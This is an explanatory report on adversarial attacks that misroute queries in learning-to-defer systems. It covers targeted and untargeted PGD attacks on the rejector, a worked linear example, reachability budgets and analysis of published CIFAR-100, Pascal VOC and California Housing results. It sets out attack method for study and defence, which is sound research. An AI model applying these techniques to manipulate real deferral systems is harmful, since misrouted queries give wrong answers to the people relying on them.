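# Adversarial attacks on query allocation in learning-to-defer systems

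## What does a learning-to-defer system decide, and how?

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing work between a predictive model and other decision-makers. For each input, such as a medical scan or a typed question, the system either answers with its own model or passes the input to another decision-maker, such as a human specialist, a larger model or a paid outside service. A trained function makes that choice, and trained functions can fail badly on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. In an adversarial attack on query allocation, the attacker exploits this weakness by changing the input slightly so that the wrong party answers it.

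Anything in the system that can answer a query is an agent. The main model is agent 0, and agents 1 to $J$ are the experts. Despite the name, an expert may well be worse than the main model. Every agent has a cost on every input. The main model's cost is its error, which in classification is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An expert's cost is its error plus a fixed consultation cost $\beta_j$, which might represent a doctor's fee or the computing bill of a large model. Because errors and fees are on one scale, the operator must decide how much a mistake costs relative to a consultation. At a consultation cost of 0.1, ten consultations cost as much as one wrong answer.

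### Deferral and abstention

An older, simpler version of this idea lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied such classifiers in papers of 1957 and 1970, along with the trade-off between how often they err and how often they decline. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the work that followed. A common method is to abstain whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the usual assumption is that abstaining carries the same penalty on every input. This set-up does not specify what happens to an input after the model abstains.

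Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that when a model abstains, somebody else usually has to decide, and they make mistakes too. Their example is a model for detecting melanoma that does poorly on tumours without pigment. An abstaining model would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. The paper also shows that abstention is a special case of deferral. The training objective for abstention adds a constant penalty for each declined input, while the objective for deferral adds the outside decision-maker's loss on that input. If that loss is the same for every input, adjusting the constant makes the two objectives identical.

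An attacker has more options in the general case than against a system that can only abstain. Tampering with an abstaining system can cause or prevent a refusal. When a system has several experts that differ in quality and price, an attacker can misroute a query in several ways.

### One-stage and two-stage systems

Madras and colleagues trained the model and the deferral rule together for problems with two classes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended this to many classes. Their training loss generalises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and they proved it consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the true loss from the system's decisions. Systems that learn the predictor and allocation rule together are called one-stage systems. They typically score the possible labels and the experts in one list, then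 predict the top entry if it is a label or defer to it if it is an expert.

Later work added more experts. In Mao's one-stage experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system's accuracy rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. When each expert also carried a base penalty, higher for larger models, the third expert added almost nothing (76.3% against 76.4%).

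A two-stage system learns to allocate inputs after its agents are in place. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, train the predictor with an ordinary loss, fix it, and then learn only the function that assigns inputs to agents. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) extends the method to numerical targets and notes that retraining an existing predictor is often too expensive or too slow. (Madras and colleagues also wrote of two stages, but they meant that the model acts first and the human second in each decision.) One-stage and two-stage training both remain in use, and Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, have proposed a loss that works for either.

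*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025), the first broad study of attacks on allocation, is about two-stage systems. The notation below follows that paper.

### The rejector and the deferral loss

The component that allocates queries is the rejector, a name left over from the abstention literature. It is a function $r$ that takes an input $x$ and an agent $j$ and returns a score, $r(x,j)$. The query goes to the agent with the highest score. How far ahead the winner is makes no difference: a lead of 0.001 sends the query to the same place as a lead of 10. The system then bears the cost of the chosen agent, and this is the deferral loss:

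$$\ell_{\text{def}} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j \,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of agent $j$, $r(x)$ is the winning agent, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

During training, the operator can compute all the costs because the data include the right answers and the agents' responses. In use, the right answers are unavailable and the rejector receives only the input, so the best it can do is pick the agent with the lowest average cost for similar inputs. An attacker who controls the input therefore controls all the information the rejector uses to allocate the query.

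Suppose a system has a main model and two experts, and the main model gets an input wrong. Expert 1 gets it right and charges 0.1. Expert 2 gets it wrong and charges 0.3.

| Agent | Error | Consultation cost | Cost $c_j$ | Complementary cost $\tau_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1 | none | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Expert 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Expert 1 is the right choice, with a deferral loss of 0.1. The loss from sending the query to expert 2 is thirteen times as high, and higher than the loss from not deferring.

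The last column of the table is needed for training. The complementary cost of an agent is the sum of the costs of all the other agents:

$$\tau_j = \sum_{i \neq j} c_i$$

Expert 1's complementary cost is 1.0 + 1.3 = 2.3. The agent with the lowest cost always has the largest complementary cost, because the sum leaves out only its own cost.

### The surrogate loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This does not work on the deferral loss, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the scores in the example are 0.5 for the main model, 0.4 for expert 1 and 0.1 for expert 2, which gives a loss of 1. Raising expert 1's score to 0.45 leaves the loss at 1, and it drops straight to 0.1 once that score passes 0.5. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

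To build one, Montreuil and colleagues first rewrite the deferral loss in terms of complementary costs:

$$\ell_{\text{def}} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j \,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq j] \;+\; (1-J)\sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j$$

The second sum does not depend on the rejector, so training can ignore it. The remaining term adds a penalty for each agent the rejector does not choose, equal to that agent's complementary cost. In the example, choosing expert 1 incurs the penalties for the main model and expert 2, which total 1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5. Subtracting the constant, 2.4, gives the true cost of 0.1. The largest single penalty, 2.3, is for not choosing expert 1.

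Putting a smooth function in place of each indicator gives the surrogate. With cross-entropy it is

$$\Phi_{\text{def}} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq j} e^{\,r(x,i)-r(x,j)}\Big) = -\sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j \log q_j$$

where $q_j = e^{r(x,j)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,i)}$ is agent $j$'s softmax share. The shares are positive, add up to 1 and have the same order as the scores.

Minimizing the surrogate gives the lowest-cost agent the highest score. A general formula for weighted cross-entropy in Montreuil and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the slope of the surrogate with respect to agent $i$'s score as $Tq_i - \tau_i$, where $T$ is the sum of all the complementary costs, here 4.8. If the three scores start out equal, every share $q_i$ is one third and $Tq_i$ is 1.6. The slopes are then +0.2 for the main model, −0.7 for expert 1 and +0.5 for expert 2. Gradient descent moves against the slope,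 so it raises expert 1's score and lowers the other two. It converges when each share equals $\tau_i/T$, which is about 0.29 for the main model, 0.48 for expert 1 and 0.23 for expert 2.

Expert 1 wins, though by less than its cost might suggest. An agent's complementary cost cannot exceed the sum of all the costs, and $T$ is $J$ times that sum, so at the minimum no agent's share can exceed $1/J$. With ten experts, even the best agent's share is at most a tenth. Expert 1's score exceeds the main model's by $\log(2.3/1.4)$, or about 0.5. A small lead is harmless on ordinary inputs, since only the order of the scores matters, but it is more of a concern when an attacker is trying to reverse that order. How far the input must move to reverse it depends on both the size of the lead and how steeply the scores change with the input.

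Cross-entropy belongs to a larger family, the comp-sum losses, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) analyse in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. Write $v$ for the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm above. A parameter $u$ then picks out the member of the family:

$$\Psi^{u}(v) = \begin{cases} \log(1+v) & u = 1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{(1+v)^{1-u}-1}{1-u} & u>0,\ u \neq 1 \end{cases}$$

Montreuil and colleagues print $1-v$ in the second line, where this report has $1+v$. The minus sign must be a slip, because the derivative in their proofs, $1/(1+v)^u$, fits only the plus sign. Also, with three equal scores $v$ is 2, so the minus sign would require fractional powers of −1. Setting $u=2$ gives $1-q_j$, the mean absolute error. The undefended systems in their experiments all use $u=1$.

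The two-stage surrogate of 2023 uses different weights. As Mao sets out, the main model's term has a weight of 1 if its prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each expert's term has a weight of 1 minus the expert's cost. This also favours agents with low costs, but it requires costs between 0 and 1. Expert 2 in the example, with a cost of 1.3, would get a weight of −0.3, so the operator would have to rescale the costs first. Complementary costs avoid this problem because they are never negative.

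Consistency is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that its basic form assumes a search over all possible functions, whereas a real rejector is a network of a particular design and size. Consistency also concerns average performance on ordinary data, so it does not protect against adversarially chosen inputs.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's means

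An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have documented them in neural networks for more than a decade. In the familiar cases, the model assigns the wrong label, as when a car's vision system takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. This happens partly because an image consists of thousands of numbers, and a score that responds a little to each of them can change a lot when they all shift in the unfavourable direction. A rejector is usually a neural network too and has the same weakness, but its errors change who answers the query.

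The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The altered input $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_p \le \gamma$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\gamma$ is the limit. Under the $\infty$-norm, each number in the input may change by at most $\gamma$, and all of them may change at once. Under the 2-norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. For images, Montreuil and colleagues use the $\infty$-norm with a budget of 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by at most 8. The budget is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice, and it is a reasonable proxy for that in photographs. For a table of Californian housing data, they set the budget at a quarter of the variance of the features, but it is much harder to say what a person would notice in such a table.

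Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a harmful input within the budget. Training adjusts a network's parameters and leaves the input alone; PGD does the reverse. The attacker computes how the objective changes with each number in the input, takes a small step in the useful direction, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has overshot the budget, and repeats. For an attacker who wants to increase some loss $L$ under the $\infty$-norm, a common form of the step is

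$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)})\big)$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the return to within the budget. The deferral loss, flat almost everywhere, is as useless to the attacker as to the trainer, which is why the attacks on rejectors work on the surrogate. PGD does not always find the worst input within the budget. The damage it does is therefore a lower limit on the damage possible, and more steps or fresh starting points sometimes turn up something worse.

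How well an attacker can do this depends on their access to the system. A white-box attacker can read the rejector's parameters and compute the gradient exactly. This could be an insider, or anyone if the operator has published the parameters. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the responses, or train a substitute rejector, run PGD on it, and try the resulting inputs on the real system. To do the most damage to a learning-to-defer system, an attacker also needs to know, or guess well, the right answer and the agents' likely responses, because the rejector's parameters determine where a query will go but not which agent would handle it badly. An attacker who only wants to send queries to a particular expert doesn't need this information. A black-box attacker also has to find out which agent answered, which a signature, price or delay may reveal.

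## How can a small change to the input send a query to the wrong agent?

A rejector sends each query to the agent with the highest score, so an attacker can misroute a query just by changing which agent scores highest, without altering the agents. Montreuil and colleagues define two such attacks on a two-stage system. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants a bad outcome from any agent, while in a targeted attack, the attacker picks the agent in advance.

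### The untargeted attack

The untargeted attacker looks for the altered input that makes the surrogate loss as large as possible:

$$x'_{\text{untargeted}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \gamma}\ \sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j\,\Phi^u_{01}(r, x', j)$$

The "arg max" is the input $x'$ that makes the sum largest among those within the perturbation budget $\gamma$ of the original input $x$. The weight $\tau_j$ is agent $j$'s complementary cost, which depends on the right answer and on the other agents' answers and fees. The last factor, $\Phi^u_{01}(r,x',j)$, is the smooth penalty for not choosing agent $j$. With cross-entropy ($u=1$), it equals $-\log q_j(x')$, where $q_j(x')$ is agent $j$'s softmax share at the altered input. The penalty is about 0.7 when the share is a half and 2.3 when it is a tenth.

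Each term of the sum grows as one agent's share shrinks. The shares always add up to 1, so they cannot all shrink together, and the result depends on which terms have the largest weights. The agent with the lowest cost has the largest complementary cost, so an attacker usually increases the sum most by lowering that agent's share. Maximising the sum therefore tends to take a query away from the agent that should have it, although the formula does not single out that agent.

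The altered input $x'$ appears only in the penalty. Montreuil and colleagues compute the weights from the original input $x$ and keep them fixed because they assume that the change to the input affects the rejector but not the agents' answers.

### The targeted attack

For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an agent $j_t$ and keeps only that agent's term, which they now make as small as possible:

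$$x'_{\text{targeted}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \gamma}\ \tau_{j_t}\,\Phi^u_{01}(r, x', j_t)$$

A small penalty for not choosing $j_t$ means a large share for $j_t$, so the attacker raises the target's score relative to all the others. The target is usually an expert, but it can be the main model, in which case the attack keeps the query from reaching the experts.

A positive weight $\tau_{j_t}$ does not affect which $x'$ minimizes the expression, because it is the same for every $x'$. It does not affect PGD with sign steps either, because multiplying a gradient by a positive constant does not change its sign. If the weight is zero, however, the expression is zero for every input, and the definition no longer singles out any altered input. This can happen in Montreuil and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The experts there have no consultation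 fee, so the weight, which is the target's complementary cost, is zero whenever every other agent gets the image right. An attacker would simply drop the weight, and *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) omits it from its definition of a targeted attack.

### A worked example

In the system from the previous section, expert 1 is right and cheap, the main model is wrong, and expert 2 is wrong and expensive. Suppose the input has two numerical features, and the rejector scores each agent with a weighted sum of them. This rejector is linear and simple enough to attack by hand.

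| Agent | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Expert 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

At the input (0.5, 0.5), expert 1 correctly has the highest score, and the deferral loss is 0.1. An attacker who wants to send the query to expert 2 may change each feature by up to 0.16. Of the three agents, expert 2 has the lowest weight on feature 1 and the highest on feature 2. Lowering feature 1 therefore reduces expert 2's score less than the others', and raising feature 2 increases it more, whatever the current scores are. The best attack lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2 by the full 0.16, which gives (0.34, 0.66).

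PGD gets there in four steps of 0.04:

| Step | Input | Main model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Surrogate loss | Deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5.114 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.584 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 5.146 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.568 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 5.182 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | 0.552 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 5.225 | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.536 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 5.273 | 1.3 |

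Each step reduces expert 1's lead by 0.08. The query still goes to expert 1 after the first three steps. At the fourth, expert 2 scores 0.86 to expert 1's 0.84, so the query goes to expert 2 and the cost rises thirteenfold. The surrogate loss rises steadily over the four steps, by about 3% in total.

The untargeted attack leads to the same place. At the original input the softmax shares are 0.278 for the main model, 0.415 for expert 1 and 0.307 for expert 2. The slopes of the surrogate with respect to the three scores, $Tq_i - \tau_i$ with $T = 4.8$ as before, are therefore −0.07, −0.31 and +0.37. Raising the surrogate means raising expert 2's score and lowering the other two. To turn this into a change of input, the attacker multiplies each slope by that agent's weights and adds up the results:

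$$\frac{\partial \Phi_{\text{def}}}{\partial x_1} \approx -0.07(0.8) - 0.31(1.5) + 0.37(0.2) \approx -0.44$$

$$\frac{\partial \Phi_{\text{def}}}{\partial x_2} \approx -0.07(0.4) - 0.31(0.5) + 0.37(1.2) \approx +0.27$$

The first step thus lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2, as in the targeted attack, and later steps do the same. For a linear rejector, the surrogate is a convex function of the input, so it is largest at one of the four corners of the square that the budget permits. Its value is 5.27 at the corner (0.34, 0.66) and between 5.04 and 5.15 at the other three.

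### When the untargeted attack misses

The two attacks can have different effects, and on some inputs the untargeted attack makes the right agent win by more. The surrogate is lowest when expert 1's share is 0.48 and rises as the share moves away from that value in either direction, so an attacker who maximises the surrogate may move the share in the direction that favours the right agent.

With the same rejector and costs but a starting input of (1.5, 0.5), expert 1's share is 0.65, already above 0.48, and the first gradient step raises its score further. If the budget is 0.9 per feature, the attacker could send the query to expert 2 by moving the input to (0.6, 1.4), where the surrogate is about 5.5. But the surrogate's largest value within the budget is about 7.0, at (2.4, −0.4), where expert 1 is still first and its lead has grown from 1.1 to 1.64. The surrogate is high there because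 expert 2's share has dropped below 3%, and the penalty for a tiny share is large even when a tiny share is appropriate. A perfect solution to the untargeted problem, as defined, would therefore leave the deferral loss at 0.1, although the attacker could have raised it to 1.3.

It is hard to know how often this happens with real rejectors, but an attacker can guard against it by running the targeted attack once for each agent and keeping the altered input with the highest deferral loss. Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results suggest this is worth doing, since targeting the weakest expert lowered the undefended system's accuracy more than the untargeted attack did.

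### Which agents can an attacker reach?

In the first example, a budget of 0.16 was just enough. Expert 1 leads expert 2 by 0.3, and their weights differ by 1.3 on feature 1 and by −0.7 on feature 2. If each feature can change by at most $\gamma$, an attacker can reduce the lead by at most $1.3\gamma + 0.7\gamma = 2\gamma$. The two experts can therefore be brought to a tie with a budget of 0.15, and any larger budget lets an attacker put expert 2 ahead.

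For any linear rejector, the budget at which agent $t$ draws level with the current winner $k$ is

$$\gamma_{t} = \frac{r(x,k) - r(x,t)}{\lVert w_k - w_t \rVert_1}$$

where $w_k$ and $w_t$ are the two agents' weights and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this ratio to find the class that a classifier can most easily mistake an image for. It carries over to a rejector with agents in place of classes.

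Sending the query to the main model is much harder than sending it to expert 2. The main model starts 0.4 behind expert 1, and its weights differ from expert 1's by only 0.7 and 0.1, so closing the gap requires a budget of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This is more than three times the budget needed for expert 2, even though the main model starts only slightly further behind, because its weights resemble expert 1's and the two scores rise and fall together. With a budget of 0.16, an attacker targeting the main model can move the input only to (0.34, 0.34), where expert 1 still leads it by 0.68 to 0.41. A budget of 0.5 moves the input to (0, 0), where all three scores are zero. Beyond that, the features become negative and the main model wins. If the features cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness, no budget is large enough to make the main model win.

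The score gap alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe an allocation is. If the operator doubled every weight in the table, expert 1's lead over expert 2 would double to 0.6 and its softmax share would rise, so the rejector would look more confident. But the scores would also change twice as fast with the input, so an attacker would still need a budget of 0.15.

With more than two agents, the target has to outscore all the other agents at the same altered input, but the formula compares it only with the current winner. This comparison is enough for the agent with the lowest $\gamma_t$, which draws level with the winner first, but it may not be enough for other agents. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that the 2-norm replaces the 1-norm in the formula. The main model then draws level with expert 1 after a change of length 0.57, at the input (−0.06,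 0.42). At that input, however, expert 2 scores 0.49 while the main model and expert 1 each score 0.12, so expert 2 gets the query. To put the main model first, the attacker needs a change longer than 0.71.

An agent is reachable if a single input within the budget closes its gap to every other agent. The highest cost an attacker can cause on a query is therefore the highest cost among the reachable agents. In the example, this is 0.1 for budgets below 0.15 and 1.3 for budgets above it. Raising the budget past 0.5 also makes the main model reachable, but this doesn't increase the maximum because the main model costs less than expert 2. Some changes of agent do no damage, for instance when the new agent is also right and costs the same to consult.

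### Why small changes are enough in practice

The change in the example is large (0.16 to a feature of 0.5) because the example has only two features. With thousands of features, tiny changes to each one add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

A colour photograph 32 pixels square contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose each is on a scale from 0 to 1 and an attacker can change it by up to 8/255. Suppose also that one agent leads another by 0.5, which is roughly the lead over the main model that ideal training would give expert 1. The attacker can close that lead if the two agents' weights differ by about 0.005 per number on average, by choosing the direction of each change. If the weight differences are all about that size and each number instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically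 moves by about 0.01. A rejector can therefore cope well with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect on a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. One sign step with a budget of 0.25, on the same 0-to-1 scale, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model with two outputs, one such step finds the worst input exactly. This would also be true of a linear rejector choosing between two agents. With more outputs, there is usually no single change to the input that suits all the weights at once.

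Real rejectors are seldom linear, so the weights in the formula have no fixed values. An attacker can instead use the gradients of the scores, which act as the weights for small changes around the current input. *DeepFool* uses these gradients to treat the network as linear at the current input, moves to the estimated boundary, computes new gradients and repeats until the answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the final change 2% larger because the scores are tied on the boundary.

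They found that ordinary image classifiers have boundaries very close to the images. For GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, the average change needed to cross a boundary had a Euclidean length of about 0.2% of the image's own length. For two smaller networks on CIFAR-10, it was 2% to 3%. These figures are not for rejectors, whose boundaries separate agents instead of classes, but a rejector built from the same kind of network is likely to have similar ones. The method does not always find the smallest possible change, so the true distances may be shorter.

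### What the attacker has to know

Taken literally, the untargeted definition requires an attacker to know the rejector's gradients, the right answer, every agent's answer and all the consultation fees. An outsider attacking a live system would have to predict, for example, what a radiologist will say about a scan she has not yet seen.

A wrong guess can make the attack fail. Suppose that in the worked example the attacker believes expert 2 is right and expert 1 is wrong. The costs would then be 1.0 for the main model, 1.1 for expert 1 and 0.3 for expert 2, and the complementary costs would be 1.4, 1.3 and 2.1. With these weights, the first gradient step raises feature 1 and lowers feature 2, which is the opposite of what the attacker needs. Expert 1's lead grows, and the query still goes to the right agent.

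The targeted attack is much less demanding. Once the attacker drops the constant weight, they need only the rejector's gradients and a target agent. An attacker who wants to cause errors must still choose an agent who makes them, but it is enough to know which agents are generally weak. Montreuil and colleagues included an expert with knowledge of only 5 of the 100 classes in their CIFAR-100 system and assumed that the attacker knew this. An attacker who earns money whenever a particular expert gets a query would not need even that knowledge. The targeted attack therefore seems the more realistic of the two, at least against systems with human experts.

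Both definitions also assume a white-box attacker, although researchers have tried black-box attacks on language-model routers.

### Why robust agents do not protect the system

An agent is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to every altered version within the budget. Suppose all three agents in the example are robust. At (0.34, 0.66), expert 1 still gives its right answer, and the main model and expert 2 still give their wrong ones. But the system's answer changes from right to wrong because the query now goes to a different agent, and robustness doesn't make that agent's answer correct.

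*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for a cascade, a system that consults several classifiers in a fixed order. Each classifier comes with a test that can certify its answer as robust, and the cascade returns the first certified answer. Suppose that at some input the first classifier fails its test and the second passes with the answer "cat". At a nearby input, the first classifier may pass its test with the answer "dog", so the cascade switches from "cat" to "dog" even though it had treated "cat" as certified. Both certificates are still correct, because the first classifier certified nothing at the original input and the second outputs "cat" at both inputs.

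The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that looks for such switches and ran it on image-classification cascades that other researchers had trained. In the worst case, a cascade that certified correct answers for 97% of the test images got only 11% right under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single classifier. They had no learned rejector, but they were vulnerable because the input determined which classifier answered. For systems that select between two models, *Robust and Accurate* (2022) requires a certificate for the selection mechanism as well as for the selected model.

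Montreuil and colleagues focus on the rejector partly because operators can already defend each agent separately before the system goes into use. They hold the agents' answers fixed, which is reasonable for agents defended this way and for a human expert who would not notice the change to the input. This assumption fits less well when the agents are ordinary neural networks that also receive the altered input. Their answers may then change along with the allocation, and the actual cost could be higher or lower than the one in the definition.

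In mixture-of-experts models, the "experts" are parts of one neural network, and a small internal router selects which parts process each input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) notes that small input changes can make the router switch experts, yet in its experiments these models withstood attacks better than comparable networks without a router. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that an attacker can succeed by misleading the router or by fooling the experts it selects. They trained only the routers to resist attacks and then attacked the whole model. The routing stayed the same for 76% of the test images, but the model still got more than half of those images wrong.

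*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the experts in the models it tested were far more vulnerable than the router, and attributes this to the experts' greater complexity. An attacker facing such a system might do better to target the experts instead of the routing. That explanation would not apply to Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-100 system, where the rejector and the main model are networks of the same design.

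## How much damage do the attacks do to two-stage systems?

Montreuil and colleagues tested both attacks on three two-stage systems and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. On undefended systems, the untargeted attack cut accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs from 72.8% to 17.2%. It cut the precision score from 44.4 to 9.7 on Pascal VOC, a set of pictures in which the system has to find objects, and raised the error in predicting Californian house prices from 0.17 to 0.29. These tests make up most of the direct evidence on two-stage systems. Montreuil and colleagues said in their later study of one-stage systems that they knew of no other work on the robustness of learning to defer.

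### The three systems

The main model in the CIFAR-100 system is a small neural network that classifies 61.0% of the images correctly on its own. Montreuil and colleagues simulated the experts, assigning 58 of the 100 categories to expert 1, 47 to expert 2 and 5 to expert 3, with some overlap. Each expert is right 94% of the time on images from its own categories and guesses at random on the rest. Over all the images, expert 1 is right 53.9% of the time, expert 2 45.1% and expert 3 5.8%. The undefended rejector comes from the two-stage method of Mao and colleagues. By sending images to agents that are accurate on their categories, it raises the system's accuracy to 72.8%, almost 12 points above the main model's.

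Misrouting does a lot of damage in this design because the agents' accuracy drops from 94% to 1% outside their specialty. Few human specialists drop that far, and a misrouted query does less damage when the agents are more alike. An attacker who sends every query to one agent reduces the system's accuracy to that agent's own. If the system is right 90% of the time and the target agent 80%, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

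For the California Housing system, Montreuil and colleagues trained three networks as experts, one on houses south of latitude 36, one on houses between 36 and 38.5, and one on houses further north. Performance is measured by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Over the whole state, the experts' errors are 1.23, 1.85 and 0.91, far worse than the main model's 0.27, because each expert must also predict prices in regions it wasn't trained on. With good allocation, the system's error falls to 0.17.

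The Pascal VOC experiment has two experts, one trained on pictures with animals and the other on pictures with vehicles. Mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, measures how well a detector finds the objects of each class without raising false alarms. The main model scores 39.5, the animal expert 17.2, the vehicle expert 20.0 and the whole system 44.4. The paper defines an agent's cost on this task as its precision, which taken literally would give the best detector the highest cost. The rejector must have learned from some reversed version of this cost, or the system could hardly have outscored all its agents.

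None of the three set-ups includes a consultation cost, so the results measure lost accuracy and not wasted fees.

All the attacks are white-box and use PGD, with 40 steps on CIFAR-100, 20 on Pascal VOC and 10 on California Housing. The paper gives these step counts and the perturbation budgets only for training its defended rejector, but the tests presumably used the same ones. The step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so if the search starts from the original image, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Larger steps might have done more damage.

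### Is the fall unusually large?

PGD with a budget of 8/255 typically reduces an ordinary image classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, so a system that falls to 17.2% is not exceptionally fragile. This result is distinctive because misrouting alone can cause the damage. If the agents' answers stayed the same, the attack must have sent at least 55.6% of the images to a different agent to lower accuracy by 55.6 points.

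On image tasks, the attacked system also does far worse than the main model would do alone on clean images. Deferral adds 11.8 points to the main model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the untargeted attack leaves the system 43.8 points below the main model. On Pascal VOC, deferral adds 4.9 points and the attack leaves the system 29.8 points below the main model. The gap is much smaller on California Housing, where the attacked system's error is 0.29 and the main model's is 0.27. Dropping the experts would not necessarily make the system safe, because an attacker could then attack the main model directly.

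### How many queries does a targeted attack capture?

Montreuil and colleagues do not report what share of the queries reached the attacker's target, but readers can get a good idea of it by comparing each agent's own score with the system's score under an attack that steers queries to that agent.

| Target | CIFAR-100: agent alone | CIFAR-100: system attacked | California: agent alone | California: system attacked | Pascal VOC: agent alone | Pascal VOC: system attacked |
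|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 1.23 | 0.40 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 1.85 | 0.21 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 0.91 | 0.41 | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, attacks that steer queries to the main model, expert 1 or expert 2 bring the system to within half a point of that agent's own accuracy. The matches on Pascal VOC are just as close. A system that sends every query to one agent scores exactly what that agent scores, so the simplest explanation is that the attacks sent almost all queries to the targeted agent. An attack that diverted only some queries could produce one such match by chance, if those queries happened to be the ones the target gets wrong, but six matches out of six would be a strange coincidence.

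When an attack targets the main model, the images counted as captured probably include many that the rejector would have sent there anyway. The attack only has to keep those in place and divert the rest.

Expert 3 on CIFAR-100 is the exception, since the attacked system is still right 13.4% of the time and the expert only 5.8%. Suppose that a share $s$ of the images reaches expert 3, that it gets 5.8% of those right, and that the system still gets 72.8% of the others right. Then

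$$5.8\,s + 72.8\,(1-s) = 13.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{72.8-13.4}{72.8-5.8} \approx 0.89$$

so about 89% of the images reach expert 3. The calculation assumes that the images which escape are no easier or harder than average, which may be wrong. If the system got only half of them right, the share would be 83%, and if it got all of them right, 92%.

Some limits hold without that assumption, as long as the agents' answers stay fixed. At least 59% of the images must have changed agents, because accuracy fell by 59.4 points. No more than about 92% can have reached expert 3, because it is right on only 5.8% of all the images and other agents must have supplied the remaining 7.6 points of correct answers.

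Redirecting images to expert 3 is probably harder because a well-trained rejector gives that expert a low score on nearly every image. Expert 2 is also a poor choice for about half the categories, but its score is likely to stay fairly high when the rejector can't clearly identify the category. The attack therefore has a larger score gap to overcome for expert 3, but it still seems to succeed about nine times out of ten.

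### Why does California Housing hold up better?

If the attacks on California Housing had sent every query to one expert, the system's error would have risen to 1.23, 1.85 or 0.91, depending on the expert. The highest error in the tests was 0.41. Steering queries to the main model should give an error of 0.27 if it works every time, but the measured error was only 0.19.

The mixture calculation works here too, with squared errors in place of accuracies, because it is the squares that average. For expert 3 it gives

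$$s = \frac{0.41^2-0.17^2}{0.91^2-0.17^2} \approx 0.17$$
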